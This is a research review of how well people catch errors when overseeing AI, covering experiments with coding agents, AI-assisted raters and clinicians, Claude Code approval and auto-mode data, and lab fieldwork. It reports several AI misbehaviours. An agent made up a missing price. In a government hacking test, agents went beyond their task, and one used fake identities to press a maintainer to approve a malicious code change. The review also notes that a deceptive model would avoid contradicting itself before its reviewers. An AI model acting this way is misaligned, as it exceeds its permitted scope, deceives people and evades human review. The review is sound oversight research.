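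Employers can pay reviewers to check carefully, but Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, professors at the Wharton business school, find that the pay needed for consistent checking rises sharply as AI becomes more reliable, according to the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative. Suppose, for example, that a careful check takes effort that the reviewer values at $1, and that the employer discovers a skipped check only when an error gets through, in which case the reviewer loses the pay for that item. If 1 output in 100 is wrong, skipping the check saves the reviewer $1 but carries a 1% chance of losing the pay, so the pay has to be at least $100 per item. If 1 in 10,000 is wrong, it has to be at least $10,000.

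Bastani and Cachon call this a contracting paradox. A company might rationally prefer a less reliable AI because people will keep checking it, or it might give up on human review and accept occasional failures. They suggest that companies would do better with an AI whose weak points are predictable, so people can focus their checks there. Seeded errors could also lower the cost. If 1 output in 100 contained a seeded error, and the employer noticed whenever a reviewer missed it, the required pay in the example would fall from $10,000 to about $100.

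In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* (2023), unequal rewards improved the detection of rare targets, but how often a target appeared had more influence than its reward. Knowing that a target matters may not be enough to offset its rarity. In Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers*, Wolfe argues that people have surprisingly little voluntary control over how they respond to rarity.

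### Carrying a miss rate over to rarer errors

A developer should not apply a miss rate from a test with many errors to rare errors without adjusting it. In the experiments that compared an error frequency of 50% with one of 1% or 2%, the miss rate was between two and a half and just over four times as high when errors were rare. If reviewers miss 5% of errors in a test where half of the items are wrong, these ratios suggest they would miss about 12% to 21% at a frequency of 1%. An agent that proposes 10 harmful actions a month would then get one or two past its reviewer each month, instead of one every two months. This calculation is only a rough stress test, and nobody has good data for an error rate of 1 in 10,000.

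A better adjustment would use the false alarm rate, which a company can measure at work without waiting for real errors, since nearly all outputs are correct. Suppose reviewers catch 95% of errors in the test and flag 5% of correct outputs, which gives a sensitivity of about 3.3. If the same people flag only 0.1% of correct outputs at work, their threshold for flagging has risen, and their miss rate is about 42% according to signal detection theory.

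That method assumes that reviewers search as thoroughly at work as in the test, so the result may be too optimistic. In the mammogram experiment, which allows a rough check, the radiologists flagged 27% of healthy cases in the laboratory and 20% in the clinic. A change in threshold alone would have led them to miss about 17% of the cancers in the clinic, but they missed 30%. With just 50 healthy cases, chance could account for the difference. Until someone collects more data, a safety case should treat a miss rate adjusted in this way as a minimum for the true rate.

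## What happens in experiments where people check the work of AI?

Most of the evidence on missed errors comes from pilots, drivers, airport screeners and radiologists. A developer might object that it doesn't apply to people who review the work of AI. A pilot has seconds to notice an aircraft on the runway, whereas an engineer can read a change to a program twice, run it and ask the AI to explain it, and so might catch most errors, even unexpected ones.

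Researchers have tested part of this objection by having people check an AI's work. People missed many errors despite having time and tools, and they were often confident in wrong answers. But about a quarter or more of the AI's outputs were wrong in these experiments, and most sessions lasted around an hour. The experiments therefore provide much better evidence about whether people can catch an AI's errors than about whether they would catch one after the AI had worked correctly for months.

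### Programmers and hidden defects

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) ran the experiment closest to ordinary code review. They gave 36 people with at least basic knowledge of the Python programming language six short tasks to complete with a coding agent. In each task the agent wrote one function, and participants could read the code, edit it, run it on their own examples or question the agent. They could move on only after the code passed automatic checks. The researchers told them that these checks covered only basic functionality and did not guarantee that the code met every requirement.

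The agent wrote correct code in two of the six tasks. In two more, its code failed the checks, and a comment explained what was wrong. In the other two, the code passed the checks but contained a hidden defect. In one of these, the agent was supposed to total each member's charges minus refunds, but its code ignored the refunds. A participant could expose this by entering a charge and an equal refund, which should give a total of zero.

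In each of two rounds, participants completed three tasks, one of each kind. They saw their first-round results before starting the second round. They fixed 10 of 36 hidden defects (27.8%) in the first round and 18 of 35 (51.4%) in the second. Success ranged from 8% for a function that merged overlapping class times to 75% for one that handled refunds. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of hidden defects and beginners fixed 17%, but people who often used AI agents did no better than those who seldom did.

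Dissanayake and colleagues traced what people did in each task with a hidden defect, and found that few of the misses came from not checking at all.

| Share of tasks in which participants | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Did more than run the compulsory checks | 91.7% | 91.4% |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 50.0% | 62.9% |
| Produced evidence that revealed the defect | 41.7% | 57.1% |
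| Recognised the defect | 30.6% | 54.3% |
| Fixed the defect | 27.8% | 51.4% |

Participants most often missed the defect because their checks could not have revealed it. Many reran the example they had been given, or asked the agent to check its own code without saying what to look for. Among participants who did produce evidence of the defect, 4 of 15 in the first round did not recognise it, compared with 1 of 20 in the second. They resemble the students in the life-support simulation who opened the right readings but did not take in what the readings showed.

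Participants checked about as often in both rounds, so the improvement came from better checks and a better understanding of the results. The gains in recognising and fixing defects remained after the researchers allowed for differences between tasks. The gains in the two earlier steps were small enough to be due to chance.

Some participants relied on the automatic checks despite the warning about them. One ran the tests, saw everything pass and "assumed the solution was correct". Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed professional developers, some of whom also treat passing tests as a guarantee that an agent's code is correct.

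Participants were also poor judges of whether they had missed something. After each task, they rated their confidence that the final code met all the requirements. They chose 4 or 5 on a five-point scale in 34 of the 43 tasks (79%) where they left a hidden defect in place. After they saw their results, their average confidence on tasks with hidden defects barely changed, going from 4.17 in the first round to 4.09 in the second. A company would therefore learn little about its reviewers' miss rate by asking them how sure they are.

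Participants' ratings of their own thoroughness were more informative, but only when compared with the same person's other ratings. The sixteen participants who fixed one hidden defect and missed the other rated themselves an average of 0.93 points more thorough on the one they fixed. Participants also spent longer on tasks where they fixed the defect (10.8 minutes) than on tasks where they did not (5.8 minutes). Some of the extra time may have gone into the repair itself, so the gap does not prove that slower reviewers catch more. Eye movements and heart rate did not reliably distinguish fixed defects from missed ones.

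### Is this a first-failure effect?

Participants missed 72% of hidden defects in the first round and 49% in the second, after they had encountered failures and learned of any they had missed. This looks similar to the pattern in the pooled flight simulator studies, where pilots missed first events more often than later ones. One programmer said that after failing a task that seemed to have gone well, they suspected "a trap in the questions" and checked more carefully in the second round.

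The order of tasks within a round may also have mattered. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects (50%) that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 (9.1%) when one correct task came in between. If that difference is real, a single success undid most of the benefit of a failure. In earlier interviews by the same team, a regular AI user described how this can happen: "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless."

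However, the improvement between rounds could have several other explanations. After the first round, participants saw results showing that their code contained errors they had overlooked, which is feedback a reviewer at work may never get. They had also had three tasks to practice using the interface and thinking up tests. And each participant got the three kinds of task in the same order in both rounds, so anyone who spotted the pattern would have known which task to distrust.

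The comparison within rounds has different weaknesses. Different tasks tended to fall in different positions, and some defects were much harder to find than others. The gap between 50% and 9.1% remained after a statistical adjustment for this, but the lower figure comes from only six people. Even if their 11 attempts were independent, the data would be compatible with a true rate from almost zero to about 41%. Overall, participants also fixed about two in five hidden defects whether the visible failure came earlier or later in the same round. If a failure made people more careful for long, the difference should have been clearer.

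Neither comparison isolates the effect of seeing the agent fail for the first time. Half of the participants saw a visible failure before their first hidden defect, so the first round mixes people who had already seen the agent fail with people who had not. The published before-and-after comparison combines both rounds, and by the second round everyone had seen failures. A fairer test would compare the two halves of the participants in the first round alone, but the experiment was too small for that. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as the one between the rounds, it would have needed about 70 people in each group, and it had 18.

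Dissanayake and colleagues are similarly cautious, and describe the evidence that attention briefly returns as suggestive. The experiment is much stronger evidence that people can check an agent's code, feel confident and still miss a defect that a simple test would reveal.

### Raters with help from an AI

The programming experiment cannot show whether seeing an AI's answer makes people worse at spotting that the answer is wrong, because everyone in it worked with the agent. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) studied this with 416 raters and 3,957 questions, including whether a plan for a robot was unsafe and whether an AI was being deceptive. Some raters worked alone, while others saw up to three possible answers from Anthropic's Sonnet, each with a short reason. In a third version, Google's Gemini split a question into parts and suggested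 answers to the parts it was confident about. At least three people answered each question in each version, and the researchers took the most common answer as the result.

On the questions that Sonnet got wrong by itself, raters were right 36.7% of the time when working alone and 20.6% of the time with Sonnet's help. The results for Gemini were similar, at 36.2% alone and 21.8% with help.

This barely showed in overall accuracy, which was 62.5% for raters working alone and 61.7% for raters with Sonnet's help, because raters with help did better on the questions that Sonnet got right. But a reviewer's job is to catch the AI's mistakes, and raters with help did much worse on the questions that Sonnet got wrong. Raters working alone correctly answered about 500 of these roughly 1,370 questions, while raters with help correctly answered about 280.

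Showing people several possible answers did not solve the problem. In one set of questions about deception, when Sonnet's preferred answer was wrong but another on the list was right, raters who picked from the list chose the right answer only 11% of the time. Choosing at random from three answers would have given about 33%. The list was in random order and did not show which answer Sonnet preferred, so raters cannot have just followed its ranking. Sonnet may have given more persuasive reasons for its preferred answer, or raters may have favored the wrong answer for the same reasons Sonnet did.

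The questions about unsafe plans are the closest to an oversight task. On detailed plans, raters working alone missed 10.3% of the unsafe ones. Raters with Sonnet's help missed 18.8%, and those with Gemini's help missed 15.1%. Nearly twice as many unsafe plans would therefore get through with Sonnet's help as with raters working alone.

Shi and colleagues do not claim that the help caused these differences. They recruited people for each version separately and cannot show that they assigned help at random, so the groups may have differed in skill or effort. Just 11 people made all the unaided judgements about robot plans, so a few unusually careful ones could account for much of the gap. The definition of a wrong answer also adds some noise, because it was based on the models' separate attempts at the questions rather than the advice that raters saw. For two of the eight sets of questions,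 the models could search the web in those attempts but not when advising.

The choice of questions also limits what we can learn from the figures about rare errors. Shi and colleagues wanted questions on which people and AI could both contribute, so they kept only sets on which a test model scored below 70%. Sonnet was wrong on about 35% of the final questions. A more reliable AI would make different mistakes, and this experiment doesn't show whether people would find them easier or harder to catch.

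### Randomised trials with professionals

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan that provides evidence that wrong advice itself does damage. All had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose whether to consult recommendations from ChatGPT. The researchers randomly chose half of the doctors to receive recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

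Doctors given sound recommendations averaged 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed ones averaged 73.3%, a difference of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. These averages cover all six cases, but the second group received flawed recommendations in only three. If the errors did not affect scores on the other three, the loss on the flawed cases was about 28 points. The course did not make the doctors immune to bad advice. It may still have helped, but the trial could not show this because it had no untrained group for comparison.

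Radiologists in another experiment first saw the AI succeed. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes this study by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. To build trust, the researchers made the first 10 suggestions correct. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* gives the share of mammograms that radiologists rated correctly:

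| Radiologists' experience | When the suggestion was right | When the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but when the suggestion was wrong, even the most experienced radiologists were wrong more often than right. Unlike most of these experiments, this one had a run of correct outputs before the first error. But every radiologist saw the same kind of run, so we can't tell from the study how much it contributed to their mistakes. The averages also combine all 12 wrong suggestions, so they don't show whether the first misled people more than the last.

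People might follow a colleague's wrong advice as readily as an AI's. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) tested this in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* by changing only the stated source of a score. They asked teachers to review a student's work with a score that was deliberately too harsh or too lenient, and told some that the score came from an AI and others that it came from a person. According to Silicon Canals, the study involved 1,339 teachers in Greece, and the harsh version gave five points to work whose visible marks added up to eight.

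The Educator's *AI-generated grades less likely to be challenged by teachers* describes an experiment in which teachers could revise a score labelled as coming from an AI or a human colleague. The researchers measured how far the revised score remained from a fair one. When the original score was too harsh, this gap was 22% larger under the AI label. For example, if teachers left a colleague's score one point too low on average, they would leave the AI's 1.22 points too low. When the original score was too lenient, the gap did not differ significantly between the two labels.

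This result bears on the Gemini safety case, in which DeepMind assumed that oversight would work at least as well on AI as on employees. Teachers corrected harsh scores less when they came from an AI than when they came from a person, although the evidence in front of them was identical. The effect was modest and appeared only for harsh scores, and marking homework is very different from catching sabotage. Still, the experiment made the direct comparison that DeepMind's argument needed, and the result is some evidence against the assumption.

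### Prompts that point to possible errors

If reviewers miss errors because they check the wrong things, a system could prompt them to check more useful things. Such a prompt is a kind of nudge, which changes how people see a choice but leaves them free to decide.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes three studies of an agent that uses a web browser. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company. In the first, participants used the agent's normal display, which lists its steps with screenshots and summaries. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. For six participants, the agent could not find the price of a youth ticket and made up an estimate. Only three of the six noticed, and none of those three reached the correct answer.

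The second study compared three summaries of the agent's work. People correctly judged 39% of the wrong answers when they saw a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% when they saw a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process looked reasonable, and a flowchart shows the process but not how well the agent carried out each step. However, each summary was used with different tasks, so some of the gap may reflect errors that were easier to spot.

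The final study compared the normal display with a version that added a list of requirements and assumptions, each linked to the relevant evidence. It used eight answers, half of them wrong. People made 35 correct judgements out of 48 (73%) with the normal display and 37 (77%) with the new one. The published figures imply that they accepted 11 of 24 wrong answers with each display, so the new one didn't help them catch more errors. Accuracy was slightly higher because they rejected two fewer correct answers.

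The new display did make people more confident when they accepted wrong answers. Their average confidence rose from 3.6 to 4.8 on a seven-point scale, possibly because the display put a green tick beside each requirement the agent reported meeting, even when the agent was mistaken. People also found errors about 40 seconds faster with the new display, but there were so few participants that this could be due to chance.

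Arguments against an AI's answer may help people check it more than a tidier account of the AI's work does. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) studies scalable oversight, or how people can supervise AI systems that know more than they do. In the first experiment, 192 people each answered four difficult questions about law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. They could discuss each question with a language model. The researchers told them that the model was usually but not always correct, and its answer was wrong on one of the four questions.

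Half of the participants first read two arguments written by the model, one for each possible answer. On questions the model got wrong, these participants were right more often than those who had not read the arguments, though the researchers had not planned this analysis in advance. In general, the odds they gave to the model's answer being right also rose less during the conversation, about threefold compared with fivefold in the other group. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly, at 73% with the arguments and 69% without.

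Across both groups, people were right on 72 of the 192 questions that the model got wrong. In 20 of these, the model switched to supporting the correct answer during the conversation. In 40 others, people noticed the model contradicting itself, worked out the answer from information it gave them, or both. That is encouraging, but a more capable model might contradict itself less often, and one trying to deceive its reviewer would avoid doing so.

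In a second experiment, Recchia and colleagues gave some people a list of questions to research, which the AI had written to help them check its answer. The list did not help, as people with it were right 73% of the time and people without it 74%. Experts judged that only about 40% of the questions were likely to lead a non-expert in a useful direction. A company has the same problem if it asks an AI to guide the people reviewing that AI's work, because the AI cannot direct them to errors it has not detected.

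### Forming a view before seeing the AI's answer

Another remedy is to have reviewers commit to their own answer before they see the AI's. A reviewer who has already diagnosed pneumonia at least has to notice if the AI disagrees. Shi and colleagues suggest this for future work but did not test it.

Recchia and colleagues had every participant in both experiments begin this way, but this did not stop people from accepting wrong answers from the AI. In the first experiment, people gave the model's answer a probability of 53% on average before they knew what it was, and 81% after the conversation. The odds they gave it rose by a factor of about 4.5 when it was right and 2.2 when it was wrong. Their final accuracy was 71%, lower than the 75% they would have reached by always accepting the model's answer.

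The second experiment gave people far more time. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers each worked through 48 questions. For each one, they first estimated which answer was right, then read the AI's answer and reasoning, and then researched the question online for about 20 minutes, or about 16 hours per person in total. The AI was again wrong on a quarter of the questions.

After doing research, people were more confident in the AI's answer on average, even when it was wrong, although the research should have exposed many of the AI's errors. Participants who earned a $15 bonus for each correct answer showed the same pattern. Recchia and colleagues suggest that the cause is confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits what one already believes. An AI's wrong answer usually contains many true statements, and a person who confirms several of them may start to trust the conclusion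 as well.

Ten more people researched the same questions without seeing the AI's answers. They were right 73% of the time, about the same as everyone else, and the best two beat all 106 people who had seen the AI's answers. With only ten people, that could easily be luck, but there is no sign that the AI's answers made people better judges.

These experiments suggest that forming a view first offers little protection to people who have no firm view to begin with. Participants in the first experiment were right only 55% of the time on questions with two possible answers before they spoke to the model. A radiologist who has already seen a tumour has more reason to resist an AI that reports none. The experiments do not show that forming a view first is useless, because every participant did so.

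Unlike those experiments, *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* compares people who made a judgement before seeing an AI's recommendation with people who saw the recommendation first. This comparison can show whether an independent judgement helps people resist bad advice. The first group listened to a recording of a heart, classified it as normal or abnormal and rated their confidence. After seeing the recommendation, they could replay the recording and answer again.

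Comparing each person's answers before and after they see the AI's advice also helps separate two kinds of miss. Suppose the AI calls an abnormal heartbeat normal. If a person first hears it as abnormal and then changes their answer to agree with the AI, the advice caused the miss. If they called it normal from the start, the abnormality was too hard for them to hear, and the AI failed to help. A test that records only the final decision would count both as the same kind of miss, although a different way of showing advice might fix the first and better training might fix the second.

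### How the experiments compare with real oversight

| Experiment | What participants were told | Share of items wrong | Time spent | Does it separate the first error from later ones? | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dissanayake and colleagues | Passing the checks did not guarantee correct code | 4 of 6 tasks, 2 with hidden defects | Six tasks, about 8 minutes each for those with hidden defects | Not cleanly | Fixed 28% of hidden defects in round 1 and 51% in round 2 |
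| Shi and colleagues | How to do the task and, in one version, how the help worked | About 35% | About an hour per session | No | Right on 37% of Sonnet's errors alone and 21% with its help |
| *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* | How to evaluate AI output, in a 20-hour course | 3 of 6 cases in one group, none in the other | 75 minutes | No | Flawed advice lowered scores by 14 points |
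| Dratsch and colleagues, in *Augmentation or erosion?* | The suggestions came from a new AI product | 12 of 50, none in the first 10 | 50 mammograms | No | Right on 20% to 46% of cases with wrong suggestions |
| Goulas and colleagues | An AI or a person had given the score | All | A marking exercise | No | 22% more unfairness left in harsh scores labelled as AI |
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, final study | Decide whether each answer is correct | Half | An hour | No | Accepted 11 of 24 wrong answers with either display |
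| Recchia and colleagues, first experiment | The model is right most of the time, but not always | 1 in 4 | About half an hour on four questions | No | Right on 38% of questions the model got wrong |
| Recchia and colleagues, second experiment | The same | 1 in 4 | About 16 hours over several weeks | No | Research raised confidence in wrong answers |

Even the lowest error rate in the table, 24%, is 2,400 times that of an agent that makes one serious error in 10,000 actions. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence of how people respond to differences in error rate. Its 577 participants each saw ten diagrams made by an AI, of which one, three or five were wrong. They then bid for the chance to use the AI on new tasks, with a reward of 50 cents for each success. The average bid was 27 cents after one error,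 24 after three and 21 after five.

People therefore rely less on an AI when they have seen it fail more often. A bid measures willingness to use a system, not how carefully someone checks it, but people who are less willing to use a system probably check it more carefully. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, describes cases where clinicians' trust fell sharply after they saw an AI make errors, even though it was still performing as well as they should have expected. Participants who see an AI fail on a quarter or half of its tasks are probably more suspicious than employees who have seen it succeed for months, so the table may understate how often people miss errors in work where errors are rare.

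Other features of these experiments tend to make the miss rates too high. The researchers mostly chose or planted errors that looked plausible, whereas some of an agent's real errors may be obvious. Many participants also had little at stake. One programmer in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues said that the tasks felt unimportant and that a serious one would have deserved more checking. These effects could be large, so simply raising the miss rates would not correct them.

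### Are reviewers of AI different from pilots?

The experiments answer one part of the objection fairly well, by showing that time and tools do not ensure that people catch an AI's errors. The programmers could run the code as often as they liked but still left 61% of the hidden defects in place. The freelancers could use the whole web and had about 20 minutes for each question, yet their research made them more confident in wrong answers. Their instructions had also warned both groups that the checks were incomplete or that the AI was sometimes wrong.

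Checking AI may be harder than watching for hazards in flight, because an AI's wrong answer often comes with reasons to believe it. In the flight simulators, pilots usually missed the closest equivalent, a plausible but mistaken text instruction from air traffic control.

The objection is stronger when it concerns surprise, because none of the AI experiments clearly shows that reviewers miss first failures more often than later ones, and the size of any such effect is unknown. Developers should not apply the pilots' figures to engineers. But they also have no evidence that engineers are immune, and the programmers' results, though weak, suggest a similar effect.

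Reanalysing existing data would help only a little. In the second experiment by Recchia and colleagues, each person saw 12 wrong answers among 48 questions in random order, so researchers could compare responses to the first wrong answer with responses to later ones. But the first would come at about the fourth question on average, and three correct answers are too few to make anyone complacent. Runs of thousands of correct outputs are expensive to create in a laboratory, but they already occur in companies whose employees approve an agent's actions every day.

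## What do records from working AI oversight show?

Some people have overseen AI agents for months, far longer than any of these experiments lasted. Records of their work show how often they approve an agent's requests, when they interrupt it and how they check its results. But nobody in these workplaces knew how many errors there were to find, as an experimenter would.

### How many deployed agents depend on people

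Human checking is common among organisations that use AI agents. In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) surveyed people who build agents and analysed 86 systems in regular use or on trial. When asked how they evaluate their agent, 74% said people check its outputs and 52% said they use a language model as a judge, with many doing both.

The paper's summary says 74% of respondents depend "primarily" on human evaluation, but respondents could choose several methods, so the figure shows only that they use it. Only 31 people answered the question, and many of them came from conferences, an online course and professional networks rather than a random sample. Even with a random sample of that size, the true share could be anywhere from about 57% to 86%.

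A larger group of 60 reported how many steps their agents take before a person has to intervene. About two thirds of these agents take at most 10, and 47% take fewer than five. The survey also came with 20 detailed case studies. In one, engineers carry out the actions an agent recommends. In two others, a language model scores each answer, and experts review the low-scoring ones and a random sample of the rest.

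Pan and colleagues do not report how many errors these people miss, and some of the organisations would struggle to find out. One team built an agent that helps clinicians obtain insurance approval. The team learns of some mistakes only when they cause a financial loss or delay a patient's approval.

### Why a 97% approval rate proves little

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures, which come from its coding agent, Claude Code. By default, the agent used to ask for permission before it ran a command or changed a file. Users approved 93% of these requests according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to a later post, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The later post suggests that many users approve requests by reflex, but it also says that most requests are probably safe and routine.

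A high approval rate is weak evidence of carelessness. If 1 request in 10,000 is harmful, a reviewer who rejects every harmful request and no others will approve 99.99%. People also reject harmless requests, perhaps because they would prefer a different approach. Suppose two reviewers each see 100,000 requests, 10 of them harmful, and each rejects 3,000. Both approve 97%, even if one stops all 10 harmful requests and the other stops none.

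Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code showed them before starting work. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people scrutinise plans more closely than single commands. That may be true, but a plan contains many choices that a user may want to change, so someone who read plans and commands with equal care would still reject plans more often.

The approval rate also leaves out actions that no person sees. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some commands run without approval, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission requests. Since August 2026, new sessions on several of Anthropic's subscription plans have used "auto mode" by default, in which software decides which actions to block. A safety case that relies on human approval should therefore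 first show that people still see the requests.

There is better evidence that manual approval fails to prevent some harm. Anthropic had a model grade the harm in each of the sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety software had flagged. Among the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database. The figure for auto mode was 2.4%.

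This comparison is weaker evidence about reviewers than it seems. Users generally chose their own mode, so the two groups may have done different work. A harmful command in a manual session may also have run automatically under one of the user's own rules, without anyone reading it. Anthropic was arguing for its own product. But in a separate study, most of the paid testers, who did not know what it was measuring, also approved a dangerous command.

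### What changes with experience

People give Claude Code more freedom as they get used to it. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. The share was over 40% among users with about 750 sessions, which looks like automation complacency.

But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with about 10 sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or the user stops it. If experienced users had simply stopped paying attention, they should have interrupted less. Anthropic suggests that new users check each action beforehand, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

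This is some evidence against the idea that trust leads directly to neglect, but there are other explanations. Anthropic mentions that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input, and that the default settings push new users towards approving each action. Longer turns could also account for the difference. If experienced users' turns last 1.8 times as long, interrupting 9% of them produces the same number of interruptions per minute as interrupting 5% of new users' turns. The comparison is also partly between different people, since not everyone who tries the agent goes on to use it hundreds of times.

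Users sometimes interrupt an agent for reasons other than catching an error. Anthropic used its own model to sort 500,000 interruptions by reason. In the largest group, 32%, the user supplied missing technical context or corrections. In another 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help to carry on alone. An experienced user might therefore interrupt often and still overlook a subtle mistake.

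People also seem to be less involved in complex work. When businesses and developers used Anthropic's models through their own software, a person was involved in some way in 87% of agents' actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on highly complex ones. Anthropic considers these figures upper limits, because its model sometimes detected human involvement where there was none. Of the roughly one million actions in the sample, 0.8%, or about 8,000, appeared irreversible.

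Between August and December 2025, the average number of interventions per session by Anthropic's own employees fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The agent probably needed less correction. But a model classified each task as a success or failure, and it could have counted a task as a success despite an error that nobody had noticed.

### What reviewers did in a biology laboratory

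Usage figures do not show what people look at when they check an agent's work. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a report for the research institute Data & Society, describes fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory where a team tests whether agents can do ordinary laboratory tasks in a way that scientists would accept. The team sets a task, lets an agent run without watching it continuously, and then examines the output and the record of how the agent produced it.

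One task used video of fruit flies under a light that turned on and off. The agent was supposed to calculate each fly's average speed with the light on and with it off, and then average across the flies. Its answer fell within the permitted margin of error, and the scientists at first believed it had succeeded. When they audited the agent's steps, they found it had used a single fly to represent the group. The answer was acceptable only because that fly happened to move at close to the average speed.

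The lead researcher relied on simple visual checks to monitor the work. One task was to label when a fly's leg was on the ground and when it was in the air. A walking fly alternates its left and right legs, so the researcher plotted both and checked that the lines alternated. If they did not, something had gone wrong earlier in the analysis.

That plot can miss other errors. Some programming languages number the first frame of a video 0 and others number it 1. If an agent confuses the two, every label moves by one frame, but the program runs normally and the plot still looks right. The researcher could look for this problem because they knew about it, but someone who did not would have little reason to suspect it.

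The team also debated how detailed the agents' instructions should be. A sparse prompt left the agent to work out the method, while a detailed one supplied intermediate steps and ready-made functions. The project's supervisor worried that a detailed prompt could "smuggle a solution" into the test. In one small experiment, the agent did slightly better with the detailed prompt but cost more to run. Detailed instructions can prevent mistakes that the user foresees, but writing them takes some of the time the agent was meant to save.

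These reviewers were looking for failures and had a reference answer, yet they initially accepted the fly result. An ordinary user would probably have accepted the plausible number and checked no further. Reading the full record also takes time. Passi and Singh cite a system of five agents that exchanged 7,230 words to answer one question about the birthplaces of American presidents. At 240 words a minute, an auditor would need half an hour to read them. The fieldwork shows how a competent team can overlook an error, but it includes too few examples, all from one laboratory, to estimate how often that happens.

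### Does overseeing agents wear down the skills it needs?

Passi also wrote *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* with Margaret Mitchell and Avijit Ghosh of the AI company Hugging Face. The paper argues that "oversight degrades the overseer". It builds on the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 observation that as automation takes over more of a job, its operators get less practice and know less about the current situation, so they are least prepared when they have to step in. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi think that people who oversee agents likewise delegate the work that kept their judgement sharp, lose track of what the agent is doing, and begin to approve its actions without much thought.

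Developers often train AI on human approval. If tired reviewers approve whatever reads smoothly, training may reward confident summaries and oversimplified plans, which make later errors harder to notice.

The paper presents no new data, and its evidence comes mostly from people who used AI for purposes other than oversight. It cites a multi-hospital observational study of whether doctors who perform colonoscopies lose skill after using AI, and initial evidence of weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Neither group was overseeing an agent, and brain connectivity does not measure how well someone detects errors.

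The closest evidence comes from interviews by Dhanorkar and colleagues, in which experienced developers described taking shortcuts, such as assuming that an agent will follow its plan. Passi is also an author of that study, so it is not independent support. The habits the developers described could lead them to miss errors, but the interviews do not show that they were once better at finding errors.

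The claim that people lose skill by overseeing agents is therefore a plausible inference. The feedback loop is more speculative, and the paper calls it "potential". Testing the skill-loss claim would require measuring the same reviewers' skill before and after months of oversight, and comparing them with similar people who kept doing the work by hand.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* responds to the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. It argues that a search engine returns results for people to judge, whereas an agent acts and people have to keep up with its plan as it unfolds. Anthropic's interruption data give the objection some support, because experienced users do seem to develop a different way of supervising. Whether they also get better at catching errors is unknown.

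The earlier calculation from false alarms assumes reviewers' sensitivity stays the same, so reviewers who lose skill would miss more errors than it predicts.

### A harmful change that a person refused

Human review sometimes works even when the reviewer has had no warning. *Incident Report* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a July 2026 test of agents' hacking skills. The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off some of the developers' safeguards. In 10 of 122 runs, an agent went beyond its task and acted against real people or organisations. In the most serious case, an agent proposed a malicious change to a public software project and used fake identities to press for its approval. A human maintainer recognised the danger and rejected the change.

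The institute found no evidence of real-world harm, but it judged that the margin was narrow in several cases, "resting on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier".

The maintainer's refusal shows that a person can catch a rare, deliberately disguised error on the job. This result may not apply to an employee who reviews a company's own agent. The proposal came from a stranger, which gave the maintainer a reason for caution that an employee would lack after months of good work from a familiar system.

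The institute's own oversight was slower. The behaviour began on 25 July, and staff discovered it on 28 July, after general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system. They stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the test live, and it is now checking past tests for similar behaviour it missed.

### Errors that nobody recorded

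The maintainer's refusal is on record because the maintainer noticed the problem. If the malicious change had looked harmless to everyone, there might have been no incident to report. Records of ordinary work include errors that somebody caught and errors that came to light later, but they all omit errors that are still undiscovered. Nobody can calculate a miss rate without counting those too.

The published figures on flagged Claude Code sessions don't show what share of seriously harmful actions users miss. Suppose users approved one such action in each of 63 sessions, out of 1,000 with manual approval. Their miss rate would be 10% if they had stopped another 567 such actions, but 90% if they had stopped only 7. The published figures fit either case, and they leave out any harm that the safety software failed to flag.

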